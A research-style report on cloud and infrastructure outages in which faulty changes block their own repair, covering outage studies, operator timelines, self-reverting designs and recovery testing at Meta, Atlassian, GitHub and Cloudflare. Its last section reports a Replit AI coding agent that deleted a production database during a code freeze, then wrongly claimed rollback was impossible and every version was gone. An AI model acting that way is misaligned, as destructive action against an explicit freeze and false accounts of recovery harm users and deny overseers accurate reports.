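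A dependency fault occurs when a service fails because another service it relies on has failed. In 2024, Meta ranked these faults among the top four triggers of its severe outages and said its engineers took twice as long to mitigate the resulting outages as those with other triggers. The company did not give the number of outages, the period they covered or the mitigation times in minutes, so outsiders can't check the ratio or convert it into hours.

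The ratio also reflects much more than blocked repairs. A single request at Meta can pass through thousands of steps, and when a service many steps away fails, engineers first have to find which one it is. Meta built tools that trace a request from the user's device to the data stores, and in two of its apps these tools cut the average time to mitigate by half. Engineers therefore probably spent much of the extra time finding the fault rather than regaining access.

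With a circular dependency, engineers can know what is wrong and still be unable to fix it. Meta's engineers had a tested recovery method when their overloaded program-distribution service could not be scaled up, but the company says it is not as well prepared elsewhere. Meta says it has had several close calls of this kind, any of which could have become an outage lasting hours or even days. A count of long outages would miss these close calls.

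### What researchers have counted

*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analyses all 103 post-mortems that Google wrote about failures in its networks over two years. Google's engineers write a post-mortem, a report on causes and lessons, after each new kind of large failure. In nearly 70 of these failures, a planned operation, such as a software upgrade or a component replacement, was under way on the part of the network that failed. The operation was not always the cause, and Google carries out such operations every week, so some of the overlap may be chance. But chance is unlikely to explain an overlap in two-thirds of the failures, because the operation and the failure had to be in the same part of the network.

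About 80% of the failures lasted between 10 and 100 minutes. Govindan and colleagues do not report how often engineers rolled back. None of their 19 categories of cause covers lost repair tools, but one of their cases would fit such a category. Operators were testing a link that still carried live traffic, and the errors eventually brought down the control plane of a whole cluster of servers. The operators took a long time to find the cause because both sets of equipment that collected monitoring data were inside that cluster.

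The widest survey, *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016), is older and relies on public news stories and post-mortems. It covers 597 outages at 32 popular internet services between 2009 and 2015, but identifies a cause for only 242. Upgrades were the most common cause, with 16% of the cause labels, and configuration problems had 10%. One outage can have several labels, so the shares of outages are higher. Of the 242, 54 (22%) involved an upgrade and 81 (33%) involved an upgrade, a configuration problem or both. Some of the configuration problems came from software bugs that corrupted the settings, so the share that began with a deliberate change may be lower than a third.

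Rollback made up 8% of the fixes that Gunawi and colleagues recorded, but that total includes fixes for power cuts, broken hardware and attacks, which a rollback can't undo. The upgrade outages are a better guide. In the 27 with a known fix, engineers rolled back the software in 10, repaired it in nine and restored data in six, and some outages needed more than one remedy. The data do not show whether engineers in the other 17 had tried a rollback that failed, or had a better option. The labels cover causes, impacts and fixes, but not lost access or tools.

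Outages caused by upgrades and configuration problems tended to be shorter than those caused by power failures, bugs or human error, but almost every cause led to at least one outage of more than 50 hours. This fits the idea that engineers can usually undo a change quickly but occasionally find it very hard, although the survey cannot show what made the long outages hard to fix.

In *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, Microsoft researchers Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022) used internal records to study severe incidents at Microsoft Teams, the company's chat and video-meeting service. Satarin (2023) said in a talk on the study that the sample was 152 incidents, all with complete post-mortems. About 40% of the incidents came from bugs in code or configuration, according to a Microsoft summary by Wang, Bansal and colleagues, *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*. Engineers mitigated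 nearly 80% of those without fixing the code or configuration, and rollback was the most common remedy across all the incidents. A bug can go unnoticed for years, as one did before Cloudflare's December 2025 outage, so the 40% does not measure how many incidents began with a change.

Like Meta, Microsoft found that dependency failures took significantly longer to mitigate than most others. Wang and colleagues also attribute 30% of the delay in mitigation to manual steps. These would include work that engineers did by hand because they had lost their tools, but also ordinary checklists.

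A later paper, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), examines the most severe incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, including those that run OpenAI's models, from June 2020 to February 2024. It classifies the incidents by symptom, cause and remedy, but not by what delayed the repair. Code bugs caused 21.5% of these incidents, but the remedy was a code change in only 7.6% and a rollback in 15.2%. The paper omits the number of incidents because of Microsoft's policy, so readers cannot tell how precise these percentages are.

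The newest collection, *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), could help fill the gap. It contains 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, gathered to test how well language models can work out causes and remedies. Of these, 832 describe in free text how engineers ended the incident. Someone could use those descriptions to count the repairs that a lost channel had delayed, at least where the operator mentioned it. One report describes an ordinary rollback with everything working. In April 2022, Google reversed a configuration change that had delayed Gmail messages, and service returned to normal 1 hour and 5 minutes after the trouble began.

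### Times from the operators

Both times in the table are measured from the start of the fault. They come from the operators, in some cases through customers or journalists who copied their reports. The Rogers figures come from the outside review by Xona Partners.

| Incident | Fault identified or withdrawn | Service restored | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, 2017 | Not stated | 4 h 17 min | Control of the status page |
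| Facebook, 2021 | Not stated | Not stated | Normal and out-of-band access, many tools |
| Amazon internal network, 2021 | Not stated | 6 h 52 min | Monitoring data, systems for sending out changes |
| Atlassian, 2022 | 1 h 15 min | Up to 14 days | Customers' sites and contact details |
| Rogers, 2022 | About 14 h | About 26 h | Management network, VPN, staff phones |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 1 h 18 min | Nearly 6 days to reach 97% | Crashed computers' ability to download the fix |
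| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 10 min | Up to about 2 h 40 min | Database capacity for the restart |
| Heroku, June 2025 | 7 h 42 min | 23 h 50 min | Internal tools, status page |
| Amazon DynamoDB, October 2025 | 50 min | 2 h 37 min, but 14 h for new virtual servers | DNS automation, some internal tools |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | 1 h 59 min, when good settings went out | 8 h 24 min | A sound saved configuration, cached files |
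| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 2 h 9 min | 3 h 2 min | Staff and customer logins |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 24 min | 25 min | Staff access to tools |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | 50 min | 5 h 7 min | Deleted customer settings |

The lengths of these incidents are not comparable, because the operators measured different things. Atlassian's 14 days is how long its last customer waited, CrowdStrike's figure counts sensors back online, and Google's figure is for its slowest region.

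The share of time spent finding the fault also varied widely. Rogers spent more than half of its outage looking for the cause, and Cloudflare spent about 70% of its November outage doing so. Google had found the cause after about 6% of its outage, and CrowdStrike withdrew its file after about 1% of the time its customers took to restore 97% of sensors.

### Comparisons within a single outage

To measure the added time properly, someone would have to compare outages that had the same fault but differed in whether the channel survived. Nobody has done this. In a few outages, however, some of the affected machines or customers kept a channel that others had lost, or the operator published both times:

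- In Cloudflare's February 2026 outage, the last address blocks whose settings had been deleted came back about 2 hours and 43 minutes after engineers had restored those that still had theirs.
- The loss of their caches added about 3.5 hours to the time Microsoft's Front Door servers needed to reload in October 2025.
- Most Google Cloud regions were back within two hours in June 2025, while the one where restarting tasks overloaded the database took up to 40 minutes longer.
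- Computers that were still running received CrowdStrike's correction automatically, while many crashed ones waited for a person, in some cases for days.

These groups differed in other ways. Google's slow region was one of its largest, and Cloudflare may have dealt with the easier cases first because there were more of them. The time differences between the groups are still the best available estimates, but they range from under an hour to several days, so an average would mean little.

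None of these comparisons involves a lost network route or login, because such a loss usually shuts out all the engineers at once. For Rogers, the only available figure is the 2 hours and 7 minutes that passed before staff reached the operations centre. This is a rough minimum for the access delay, since technicians still had to travel to other sites. Facebook has published no comparable figure.

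### Which outages get a report

Operators choose which outages to explain in public. AWS publishes a full summary only when an event has broad and significant customer impact, such as the failure of a large share of control-plane requests or a total loss of power. It lists 18 events between April 2011 and October 2025. Broken tools or missing monitoring data delayed the repair in at least two of them (11%), in December 2021 and October 2025. The other summaries may contain more cases, and the percentage applies only to Amazon's largest failures.

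This pattern is likely to be over-represented in published reports of large failures, because a blocked repair makes an outage longer and operators are more likely to report on long outages. Suppose that 1,000 changes go wrong and 20 of them block their own repair. If operators publish reports on 16 of those 20 and on 49 of the other 980, then 16 of the 65 reports, or about 25%, describe a blocked repair, although the true rate is 2%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who estimates the rate from famous outages will overestimate it for the same reason.

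Operators may also leave out a lost repair tool because disclosing it is embarrassing or could help an attacker, so counts based on their reports could be too low. For example, Cloudflare's same-day account of its November 2025 outage left out the staff lockout, so a researcher using only that account would have recorded no loss of access.

The studies also miss some outages. Govindan and colleagues had no reports on repeat failures because Google does not write a post-mortem when a known failure happens again, so a fault that locked engineers out three times would appear once in their data. Gunawi and colleagues warn that popular services get more press coverage and that small outages often go unreported. Tran and colleagues left out CircleCI, Notion and Alibaba Cloud because most of their reports gave too little detail on causes and remedies. They also left out Amazon, whose reports are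 thorough, because it had only 17.

*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a public collection of availability data, gives a cause for only 2.1% of Amazon's events. It contrasts cloud services with cars, where independent bodies such as the US National Transportation Safety Board investigate failures. Only the Rogers incident in the table has times from an outside review, and that review is partly redacted.

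## Which designs keep a way back open, and how are they tested?

After a bad change, operators may be unable to reach a machine, so the safest designs put a way to undo the change inside the machine before the change begins. The firewall tool *iptables-apply* does this, and so do many routers, phones and spacecraft. Other designs keep a bad change away from the processes that serve users, or give engineers a separate way in. An unnoticed dependency can make any of these designs fail, so some companies now search for such dependencies and practice recovering without their usual tools.

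### Changes that undo themselves

Many routers offer a *confirmed commit*. The router starts using new settings at once but returns to the old ones unless an engineer confirms the change within a set time. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* gives a default of 10 minutes for this maker's routers. Suppose an engineer edits the filter that controls who may log in to a router 300 kilometres away, and forgets to include her own office's addresses:

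| Time | Router | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Starts using the new filter and starts a 10-minute timer | Sends the change |
| 14:01 | Drops her connection | Sees her session freeze |
| 14:02 to 14:09 | Keeps the new filter | Tries to log in and fails |
| 14:10 | Reloads the old settings when the timer runs out | Waits |
| 14:11 | Accepts her login | Corrects the filter and starts again |

If the filter had been right, she would have opened a second session, checked that everything worked, and confirmed the change. The second session matters because a bad filter may leave an existing connection open and block only new ones.

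With a confirmed commit, the router holds the old settings and the timer, so it can reverse the change without a network connection, a login or an engineer. Mike (2022), a network engineer posting to the NANOG list, recalled typing mistakes that had required sending someone to a site hours away to regain control. He called these "a thing of the past" for anyone who uses confirmed commits.

Engineers have to remember to use confirmed commits. Juniper's *Confirmed-commit from Junos Space Network Management Platform* describes a tool that uses them automatically for every change to a router that supports them. If an engineer forgets to confirm a good change, the router undoes it. Juniper routers send a message to everyone logged in when they undo a change this way.

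The length of the timer is a compromise. A 10-minute lockout that also cut off users would use up about a fifth of the 53 minutes a year that a 99.99% availability target allows. IP Infusion's *Commit Rollback* lists a five-minute default for another maker's equipment. Juniper allows any setting from one second to 4,294,967,295 seconds, or about 136 years, which is too long to offer any protection.

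A short timer leaves little time to notice a slow fault such as the one at Rogers. Confirming late is better because waiting does no harm if the change is good, and an engineer who can still log in can reverse a bad change by hand without waiting for the timer.

Confirmed commits might have helped Facebook more than Rogers if each of Facebook's backbone routers had kept its own timer and restored its links when nobody confirmed the change. Facebook didn't say in its post whether its routers could have reversed the command this way.

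### Two copies of the operating system

A bad update can stop the whole operating system from starting, and a timer inside that system will not run. Some devices therefore keep two copies of the system. Android's *A/B (seamless) system updates* explains that a phone installs an update to one copy while the owner goes on using the other. At the next restart, the *bootloader*, a small program that runs before the operating system, handles the switch:

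1. It starts the new copy, which has a limited number of tries. Android gives three as the usual number.
2. If the new copy works, the phone marks it as successful and keeps using it.
3. If the copy does not yet have that mark, the bootloader subtracts one try at each start, according to Android.
4. When no tries remain, the bootloader goes back to the old copy.

The phone needs no network connection and no repair from the manufacturer, whereas Quick Machine Recovery in Windows needs both.

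The success mark is the weak point, because if the phone sets it as soon as the home screen appears, a crash two minutes later doesn't count as a failed start. In 2024, some computers with the faulty CrowdStrike file ran for several minutes before crashing, so a counter that stopped once Windows had loaded might have missed those crashes.

The two copies also can't share the part that fails. If a computer had kept two copies of Windows but loaded CrowdStrike's files for both from one shared folder, the faulty file would have crashed either one. The protection lasts only until the next update overwrites the older copy, so if two updates in a row contain the same unnoticed fault, both copies will have it.

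### Two spacecraft that lost contact with Earth

Engineers usually can't repair a spacecraft in person, so they have even more reason to build in a way to undo a faulty change. On 21 July 2023, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) sent Voyager 2 planned commands that accidentally turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. The spacecraft, more than 12 billion miles away, could no longer receive commands or send data to Earth. But according to JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023), Voyager 2 resets its orientation several times a year to keep its antenna pointed at Earth. The next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the mistake.

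The controllers tried to regain contact sooner. By 1 August, they had picked up a faint signal that showed the spacecraft was still running. They then sent Voyager a command from a station in Australia to turn its antenna back, which JPL described as an interstellar "shout". DW's *NASA detects 'heartbeat' after losing contact with Voyager 2* reported that the controllers doubted it would work, but it did. The command and the reply each took 18.5 hours to travel, and full contact resumed on 4 August, two weeks after the mistake. The scheduled reset was never needed, but without it the spacecraft could have been lost if the shout had failed.

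NASA lost the Viking 1 lander in 1982, after six years on Mars. Its batteries were wearing out, and Mudgway (1983) reports in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* that engineers sent commands on 19 November to change how the lander charged them. NASA's *Viking 1* gives the date as 11 November, but Mudgway was writing within months of the loss and includes a log of the contacts. The commands overwrote the antenna's pointing data in the computer's memory, and the antenna no longer tracked Earth. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through this antenna.

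Using an old simulation program, engineers calculated that the antenna would now point at Earth only by chance on certain days. They sent commands at high power, hoping the lander would pick them up outside the antenna's main beam. Their manual procedure could load at most 24 commands at a time, and three December transmissions were invalid because the engineers left out a required sequence. By February 1983, new software let them send 30 commands every 20 minutes, but the lander never responded. NASA ended the mission in March.

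The lander had an automatic fallback. In January 1982, engineers had loaded a program to start transmitting if eight scheduled contacts in a row passed without a command from Earth, which would take about two months. They had designed it for the failure of the last receiver, and it used the same antenna, so when the pointing data was lost, the fallback transmission could no longer be aimed at Earth either.

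Mudgway's log shows that engineers expected an automatic transmission by early February 1983 and received nothing. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) gives 5 May as the first date for one. On either date, the program commanded the lander to transmit but did not point the antenna back at Earth.

The antenna may not have been the only problem. Mudgway reports that the commands should have been strong enough to reach the lander even with the antenna off target, and engineers suspected that a low-voltage switch had shut down the computer. In that case, no onboard program could have helped. If only the pointing data was wrong, a program that restored the original data after two months of silence would have given the lander roughly the same protection as Voyager 2.

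### Keeping a bad configuration away from users

Some changes crash a server before anything on it can restore the old settings. This happened to Microsoft's Front Door in October 2025, when the master process on each server crashed and took down the worker processes that served visitors. Microsoft has since separated the master from the workers. According to Tiwari and colleagues, the workers now keep serving visitors with the last known good configuration if the master crashes, but they cannot accept new settings until it recovers.

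Microsoft also designed the Food Taster, an extra process on every server that loads each new configuration before the master does. It receives no visitors' traffic. It does all the risky work of reading and checking the configuration without leaving any to run in the background, and the master loads the configuration only after the Food Taster reports that it is safe. If the configuration crashes the Food Taster, the other processes never load it. In December 2025, Microsoft planned to have this running worldwide by the end of January 2026.

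The Food Taster would probably have stopped the October fault, which crashed servers during a background cleanup after they had reported being healthy. It is less likely to catch a fault that appears only when a certain kind of request arrives, because it handles no requests. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that some bugs appear only under particular patterns of traffic or settings.

After the outage, Microsoft slowed the release of customers' changes from 5–10 minutes to about 45 minutes. It expected the Food Taster safeguard to also let it return to nearly the old speed.

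For some of its own critical services, Microsoft set up a separate group of Front Door servers that run on a configuration a day old. If a new configuration causes trouble within a day, the trouble should appear on other servers before the configuration reaches these. Most customers couldn't accept waiting a day for a new rule to take effect.

Running on old settings can be harmful, even for an hour. If a customer has just blocked an attacker's address, servers that miss the change will keep letting the attacker in. Cloudflare has reviewed this choice product by product, and its systems now use the last known good configuration where possible. If there isn't one, some let traffic through with a feature missing and others refuse it. The bot-detection software that failed in November 2025 would now reject an unreadable file and keep the old one, or let visitors through if there were no old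 one. This is reasonable for bot detection, but a product that controls access to a company's private systems should refuse visitors, because otherwise the failure would admit everyone.

Cloudflare also built Snapstone, a tool that packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the results and rolls the change back automatically if they are bad. Before this, each team had to arrange such releases itself, and many did not.

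### A second way in for staff

These safeguards all act on the machine that received the change, but engineers still need a way in when the safeguards don't cover a fault. Having a second path does not guarantee access, since Facebook's out-of-band access failed when its engineers needed it in 2021.

After its two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare audited the tools its staff need to detect and diagnose faults and change live systems. It then built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, supported by emergency scripts and proxies (servers that relay connections).

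Small teams at Cloudflare practised with the new paths first, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 people took part in an engineering-wide drill. Cloudflare says automation keeps the paths working and drills prepare engineers to use them under pressure. It also set up a team to write customer updates during outages, and that team practised too.

In its account, Cloudflare does not say how long people took to get in during the drill, or whether any of the 18 paths failed. Outsiders can therefore tell that many people have used the emergency paths, but not how well the paths worked. Cloudflare's network also keeps running during a drill, so an emergency path with an unnoticed dependency on it may pass the drill but fail in an outage.

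### Does emergency access help attackers?

An emergency login is designed to work when the usual checks do not, so an intruder who steals one may avoid the controls that would have stopped them. Each additional person with such access gives intruders another chance to steal it. This risk applies to Cloudflare, which had limited its emergency access to a handful of people and then decided to make it more widely available.

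In December 2025, Cloudflare wrote that strict controls on its tools protect customers' data and are "the right thing to do", but acknowledged that they had slowed its staff when speed mattered most. It promised faster access within its security requirements, without explaining how it would weigh speed against security. After the 2021 outage, Facebook's infrastructure chief had given more weight to security.

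A second, emergency route into a system need not admit more people. Meta says its emergency tools use the access lists that each service's owners already keep, so someone who could not change a service on an ordinary day should not be able to change it in an emergency either. Emergency access is also easier to monitor than ordinary access, because it should go unused on most days and any use can set off an alarm.

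But the extra checks can break the emergency tools. Meta found that authorisation checks had made some of its emergency tools depend on its web front end, which could well be down in the same outage. Meta also requires a security certificate for every *container*, a package in which a program runs with its own files and settings. The service that issues certificates runs in containers too, so it is hard to restart from nothing. Meta concluded that companies should work on recovery for their security systems early, because everything else needs them.

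Operators can also limit what an emergency login allows. A thief can do less damage with a login that permits only a return to an earlier version than with one that gives full control, although the earlier version may contain a security hole that an update had closed. A confirmed commit or an automatic return to old settings adds no new login, but the 2025 outages at Google, Amazon and Microsoft showed that neither fully replaces one.

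Neither Cloudflare nor Meta gives figures for misuse of emergency access. The objection that such access could be misused is strongest against permanent, broad permissions held by many people, and weak against a second route for the same few people under the same limits.

### Blocking a script from its own service

A second path for reversing a change is useful only if it shares no part with the first. GitHub's repair scripts can depend on GitHub itself in three ways, which GitHub calls *direct* (the script downloads something from GitHub), *hidden* (a tool the script uses checks GitHub for updates) and *transient* (the script calls another internal service that downloads from GitHub).

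To test whether a script still works without github.com, GitHub needed to block access for the script alone. Its database machines serve customers even while a script is running, so cutting off a whole machine would have disrupted the service.

The solution uses two features of Linux. A *cGroup* is a set of running programs that the system can limit separately from the rest, and *eBPF* lets engineers load small programs into the kernel. GitHub puts only the deployment script in a cGroup. When the script looks up a name such as github.com, an eBPF program redirects the lookup to a small server on the same machine, which checks the name against a list of forbidden ones. The filter blocks the request if it finds a match. GitHub filters by name so that it doesn't have to maintain a list of network addresses, which change too often.

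The filter also records which command made each blocked request, so the team that owns the script can see what to fix. It lists every outside domain the script contacted. Because GitHub runs the filter during ordinary deployments, a tool whose new version starts checking for updates will fail on a normal day, when someone has time to repair it.

The filter probably handles transient dependencies less well because it applies only to the script. The other internal service runs outside the script's cGroup, so it can still reach GitHub. The filter would catch the problem only if GitHub had also blocked that service or someone noticed it in the list of services the script contacted. Ordinary deployments also do not test any steps that a script takes only in an emergency. GitHub says circular dependencies can still get past the filter, which went live after a six-month rollout.

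### Restarting a service with everything else missing

GitHub starts with a working machine and removes the dependencies it knows to be dangerous. Meta's test system, BellJar, instead gives a team a set of virtual machines and blocks all network traffic by default, including traffic between programs on the same machine. The team lists the services it needs to restart its own, and BellJar allows traffic only to those. The test then runs the team's recovery commands and checks whether the service comes up healthy.

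If the test passes, Meta knows that everything the recovery path needs is on the list or in the machine itself, so the same commands should work in any outage that leaves the listed services running.

Blocking everything else matters because Meta has thousands of services and no team could name all the ones to switch off. The tests have turned up dependencies that nobody had chosen. Routine upgrades from Python 2 to Python 3 made some recovery tools depend on obscure services. Libraries that record what a program is doing could crash the tools that start containers. DNS rarely fails, so engineers also tended to forget that it runs over a network. Meta has since been changing many of its tools to accept numeric addresses.

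Teams start with all services available and remove them one at a time until the recovery fails. Meta then adds the finished test to the team's release process, so a new version that needs an additional service fails the test before it reaches live systems. Every successful test also produces up-to-date written instructions.

A single test can't reveal a circular dependency. Suppose the storage team lists the scheduler as a dependency, and the scheduler team lists the storage service. Both tests pass because each runs with the other service available, but if an outage stops both services, neither can start. To find such loops, Meta has to combine the lists from many teams, and it can do that only for services that have tests.

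BellJar finds what a service needs to start, but it finds what the service needs afterwards only if the test calls the right functions. Meta acknowledges that it has often discovered missed dependencies through production incidents. It now monitors live calls between services and asks a team to extend its test when a troublesome dependency appears.

When an inessential function has a circular dependency, Meta removes the function or lets it fail harmlessly. When an essential function has one, the team must provide what Meta calls an escape hatch, a way of starting without the other service, and test it continuously. This takes less work than rebuilding shared systems for every team, but it leaves circular dependencies in place, so safety depends on the escape hatches.

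### Atlassian's layers

Atlassian chose to remove more of the loops. In 2022 it began looking for ways its platform might be unable to restart, and it went on to run a four-year programme. Atlassian says one of the worst loops it found was between Micros, the system that deployed most of its services, and Artifactory, which stores the built software. Micros needed Artifactory and also deployed it, so if both had gone down together, neither could have come back.

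Atlassian surveyed hundreds of service owners and sorted the dependencies they reported into *hard* ones, which a service cannot run without, and *soft* ones, such as logging, which it can lose for a while. It then arranged its systems in layers and allowed each service to have hard dependencies only on layers below its own. If every service follows this rule, hard dependencies cannot form a loop, because every chain of them leads downwards. Amazon's cloud is at the bottom, so the rule does not protect Atlassian from an Amazon outage.

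In March 2023, 40 people from 26 teams spent eight hours talking through a recovery from the loss of the entire platform. The exercise covered 6.5 days of the imagined outage. Networking staff discovered during such drills that they could not rebuild the layer 4 network because its code was in storage systems higher up, in layers 17 and 36.

This drill revealed more than the ones at Rogers had, perhaps because Atlassian had already mapped its dependencies. But it was still a discussion, so it could only reveal problems the participants thought of.

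Atlassian copied the critical code to a basic Amazon storage service, moved Artifactory to another deployment system, and built a simpler tool for deploying the lowest layers. It avoided emergency-only solutions wherever it could. Engineers now build their services from the copied code every day, so a broken copy would soon stop normal work. Cloudflare instead relies on automation and drills to keep its emergency paths working.

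Atlassian's backup log store is an exception. It normally receives only a small amount of test data, and engineers will switch to it when the main system fails. It needs deliberate testing because no one would notice from ordinary use that it had failed.

The strongest test came when Atlassian built a separate cloud for government customers. Engineers had to start the platform from nothing, in the order set by the dependency map, and this revealed the remaining circular dependencies. The build did not test recovery with existing customers' data and many people trying to log in. The company says the programme removed hundreds of circular dependencies. It expects new ones and now checks its map against records of real network traffic.

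### When Meta's scheduler stopped itself

Planned tests have an advantage over real outages because someone chooses what will fail. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, June 2026), a post by Meta engineers, describes an unplanned incident at Meta in which a faulty release shut down the system they would have used to reverse it. The post does not give the date of the incident.

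Meta runs its services in containers, and a control system called Twine decides which machines run them. Each *cluster*, a large group of machines, has its own scheduler, which starts and stops containers and keeps its records in a storage system called Zelos. Twine's own components also run in containers. A separate set of schedulers manages these, so that an ordinary cluster scheduler should not be able to stop the parts it needs.

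One Zelos store was in the wrong place. An ordinary cluster scheduler controlled it, though Twine's control system depended on it. Nobody had noticed, even though Meta has tools to find exactly this kind of reversed dependency. The failure then went as follows:

1. Meta released a new version of the scheduler with a bug that made it stop containers that should have kept running.
2. The scheduler stopped the containers that ran the Zelos store.
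3. Without the store, the scheduler itself stopped working.
4. Engineers could not reverse the release in the normal way, because that required the scheduler.

Meta releases changes in stages, and the faulty version had reached only one data centre. Engineers redirected users' traffic to the others, so most users saw only a short interruption. The engineers could then work on the repair without a worldwide outage in progress.

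The engineers then used emergency tools, developed from the BellJar work, that can start a container when no scheduler is running. They identified the machines that had been running the scheduler, put the right version of the program on one of them, and started a recovery container with settings that switched off the faulty code. The scheduler came back, took control of the cluster and restarted the services that had stopped. Only then could the engineers reverse the release in the usual way, shut down the recovery container and bring users' traffic back.

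So the repair began by fixing forward and ended with a rollback. A saved copy of the old version would not have been enough, because nothing was running that could install it.

This incident is the best real-world test of these designs on record, since the fault removed the normal way back and the engineers had prepared both the staged release and the tools beforehand. It is less helpful for measuring how well the designs work, because the account comes from the team that handled the incident and gives no times for diagnosis, access or repair. Companies are also more likely to describe successful recoveries than failed ones.

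The staged release probably did more to protect users than the recovery tools. If the faulty version had reached every data centre at once, engineers would have had nowhere to send the traffic, and they might have had to repeat the same steps in each cluster while their internal tools were failing. Because only one data centre was affected, a slower repair would have reduced Meta's capacity somewhat but affected few users.

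After the incident, Meta moved the Zelos store under the control of a scheduler that does not depend on it. Meta also required the team to run regular drills with the recovery tools. Automation had been checking that the tools worked, but engineers used them so rarely that Meta doubted they could use them quickly and correctly under stress.

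## Is rollback a sufficient brake on fast changes, including those made by AI agents?

After their outages in late 2025, Cloudflare and Microsoft both chose to release configuration changes more slowly. Operators who want to keep the speed can point to rollback, and their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A fast change reaches every machine before anyone can notice a fault and step in.
2. Human approval therefore works only once, before the change starts.
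3. Some faults get past that approval.
4. From then on, only undoing the change can limit the harm.
5. An operator who can reliably undo changes can therefore afford to make them quickly.

Many systems do deploy changes very fast, but their operators choose the speed. Cloudflare's configuration system reaches most of its servers within seconds, and after its outages the company wrote that near-instant deployment is often useful but "rarely necessary". In February 2026, a Cloudflare cleanup task began withdrawing customers' address blocks one after another, and an engineer stopped it with about three-quarters of them untouched. A person can still stop a change that takes an hour. A minority of changes, such as a block on an attacker, do have to go out fast.

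An operator can also require approval between stages, and a confirmed commit requires the engineer to approve a change that is already running. She can then judge the change by its actual effects, which a reviewer can't see beforehand.

Approval does not catch every fault. Atlassian's reviewers checked a deletion script but not the identifiers it used, and CrowdStrike's own checking program passed the file that crashed its customers' computers. Even so, undoing a change is not the only way to limit the harm, which also depends on how many machines the change has reached. "Undoing" can also mean either withdrawing the change or getting the machines working again. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes, but its customers then spent days restoring their computers. To be a sufficient brake, rollback must get the machines working again, and withdrawing the change may not do that.

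Rollback is a sufficient brake only for changes that cannot damage their own recovery path. A company changing the wording on a web page can reasonably release quickly and rely on fast rollback, because it can undo a mistake in a few minutes. When it changes a firewall, a router, a login system or software that runs at start-up, its record of successful rollbacks is weak evidence that the next one will work, because those rollbacks had intact recovery paths.

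### The hours a bad change costs

The repair work after a change that breaks machines is roughly the number of machines it reaches multiplied by the time needed to repair each one. Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike file affected 8.5 million computers. Nobody has published an average repair time, but if each computer needed 15 minutes of hands-on work, the total would be 2,125,000 hours, or more than 1,000 years of full-time work for one person. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those computers first and stopped there, the total would have been 21,250 hours, or about 11 years.

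The 15-minute average could be too high or too low. Grant Thornton Australia's barcode scanners cut the work to a few minutes per PC, but many repairs elsewhere involved travel or a search for an encryption key. Some computers recovered without anyone working on them. The hundredfold reduction in repair time from the 1% stage does not depend on the average.

The saving depends on someone noticing the fault during the first stage. If *s* is the share of machines in that stage and *m* is the chance that the fault goes unnoticed there and reaches every machine, the change hits, on average, a share *s* + (1 − *s*)*m* of the machines. The table uses the same 8.5 million machines and 15 minutes, with invented values of *m*.

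| Release | Machines to repair by hand, on average | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 8,500,000 | 2,125,000 |
| 1% first, fault always noticed | 85,000 | 21,250 |
| 1% first, one fault in ten missed | 926,500 | about 232,000 |
| 0.1% first, one fault in ten missed | 857,650 | about 214,000 |
| Everyone at once, nine in ten machines repair themselves | 850,000 | 212,500 |
| 1% first, one fault in ten missed, nine in ten machines repair themselves | 92,650 | about 23,000 |

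If the first stage of a release misses one fault in ten, the average cost is about 11 times higher than if it catches them all. Shrinking that stage from 1% to 0.1% of machines then saves very little, and may reveal fewer faults because a smaller group contains fewer unusual machines. Money is better spent on watching the first stage closely and running it long enough for faults to appear. Self-repairing machines save about as much as this imperfect staged release, and they also help with the faults that the first stage misses.

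### Three brakes that can fail together

Checks before release, staged rollout and rollback each limit a different part of the harm.

| Brake | What it limits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before release | How many bad changes get out | The test lacks the data or conditions that trigger the fault, or staff bypass the check |
| Staged rollout | How many machines a bad change hits | The fault appears after the last stage, or the trigger travels separately and reaches everyone at once |
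| Rollback | How long those machines stay broken | The change cuts the route to the machines, crashes them, deletes data or gets into the saved copy |

Health checks, staged rollout and a saved configuration can all fail on the same faulty change if they rely on the same signal. If they failed independently, each on one faulty change in ten, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. But in Microsoft's Azure Front Door outage of 29 October 2025, all three relied on the servers' reports that they were healthy, and the servers crashed after sending those reports. Microsoft has since made its servers finish processing a new configuration before they report, and Tiwari and colleagues say that faults of this kind now show up within 10 seconds at every stage of a rollout.

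Front Door also shows the limits of slow releases. Microsoft releases Front Door's software over two to three weeks and holds shared security data for more than 12 hours during its rollout, while customers' settings used to spread worldwide within minutes. Both October outages came from customers' settings, which is evidence against the fastest route. But the settings caused crashes only because the software had hidden bugs, which weeks of staged release had presumably not exposed. A slow release can reveal a bug only if something triggers it during the release, which was also Google's problem in June 2025.

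One brake can make up for another's failure when the two do not share a weakness. Meta's faulty scheduler release disabled the system that would have reversed it, but the release had reached only one data centre, so Lopreiato and colleagues could send users elsewhere.

### An agent that was wrong about the rollback

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or calling another company's service. Two deletions show what can happen when an agent changes a live system.

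In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was running a 12-day experiment in building software with Replit's AI coding agent. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), it then said that a rollback would not work in this case. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also claimed every version of the database was gone. Soon afterwards he added that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work".

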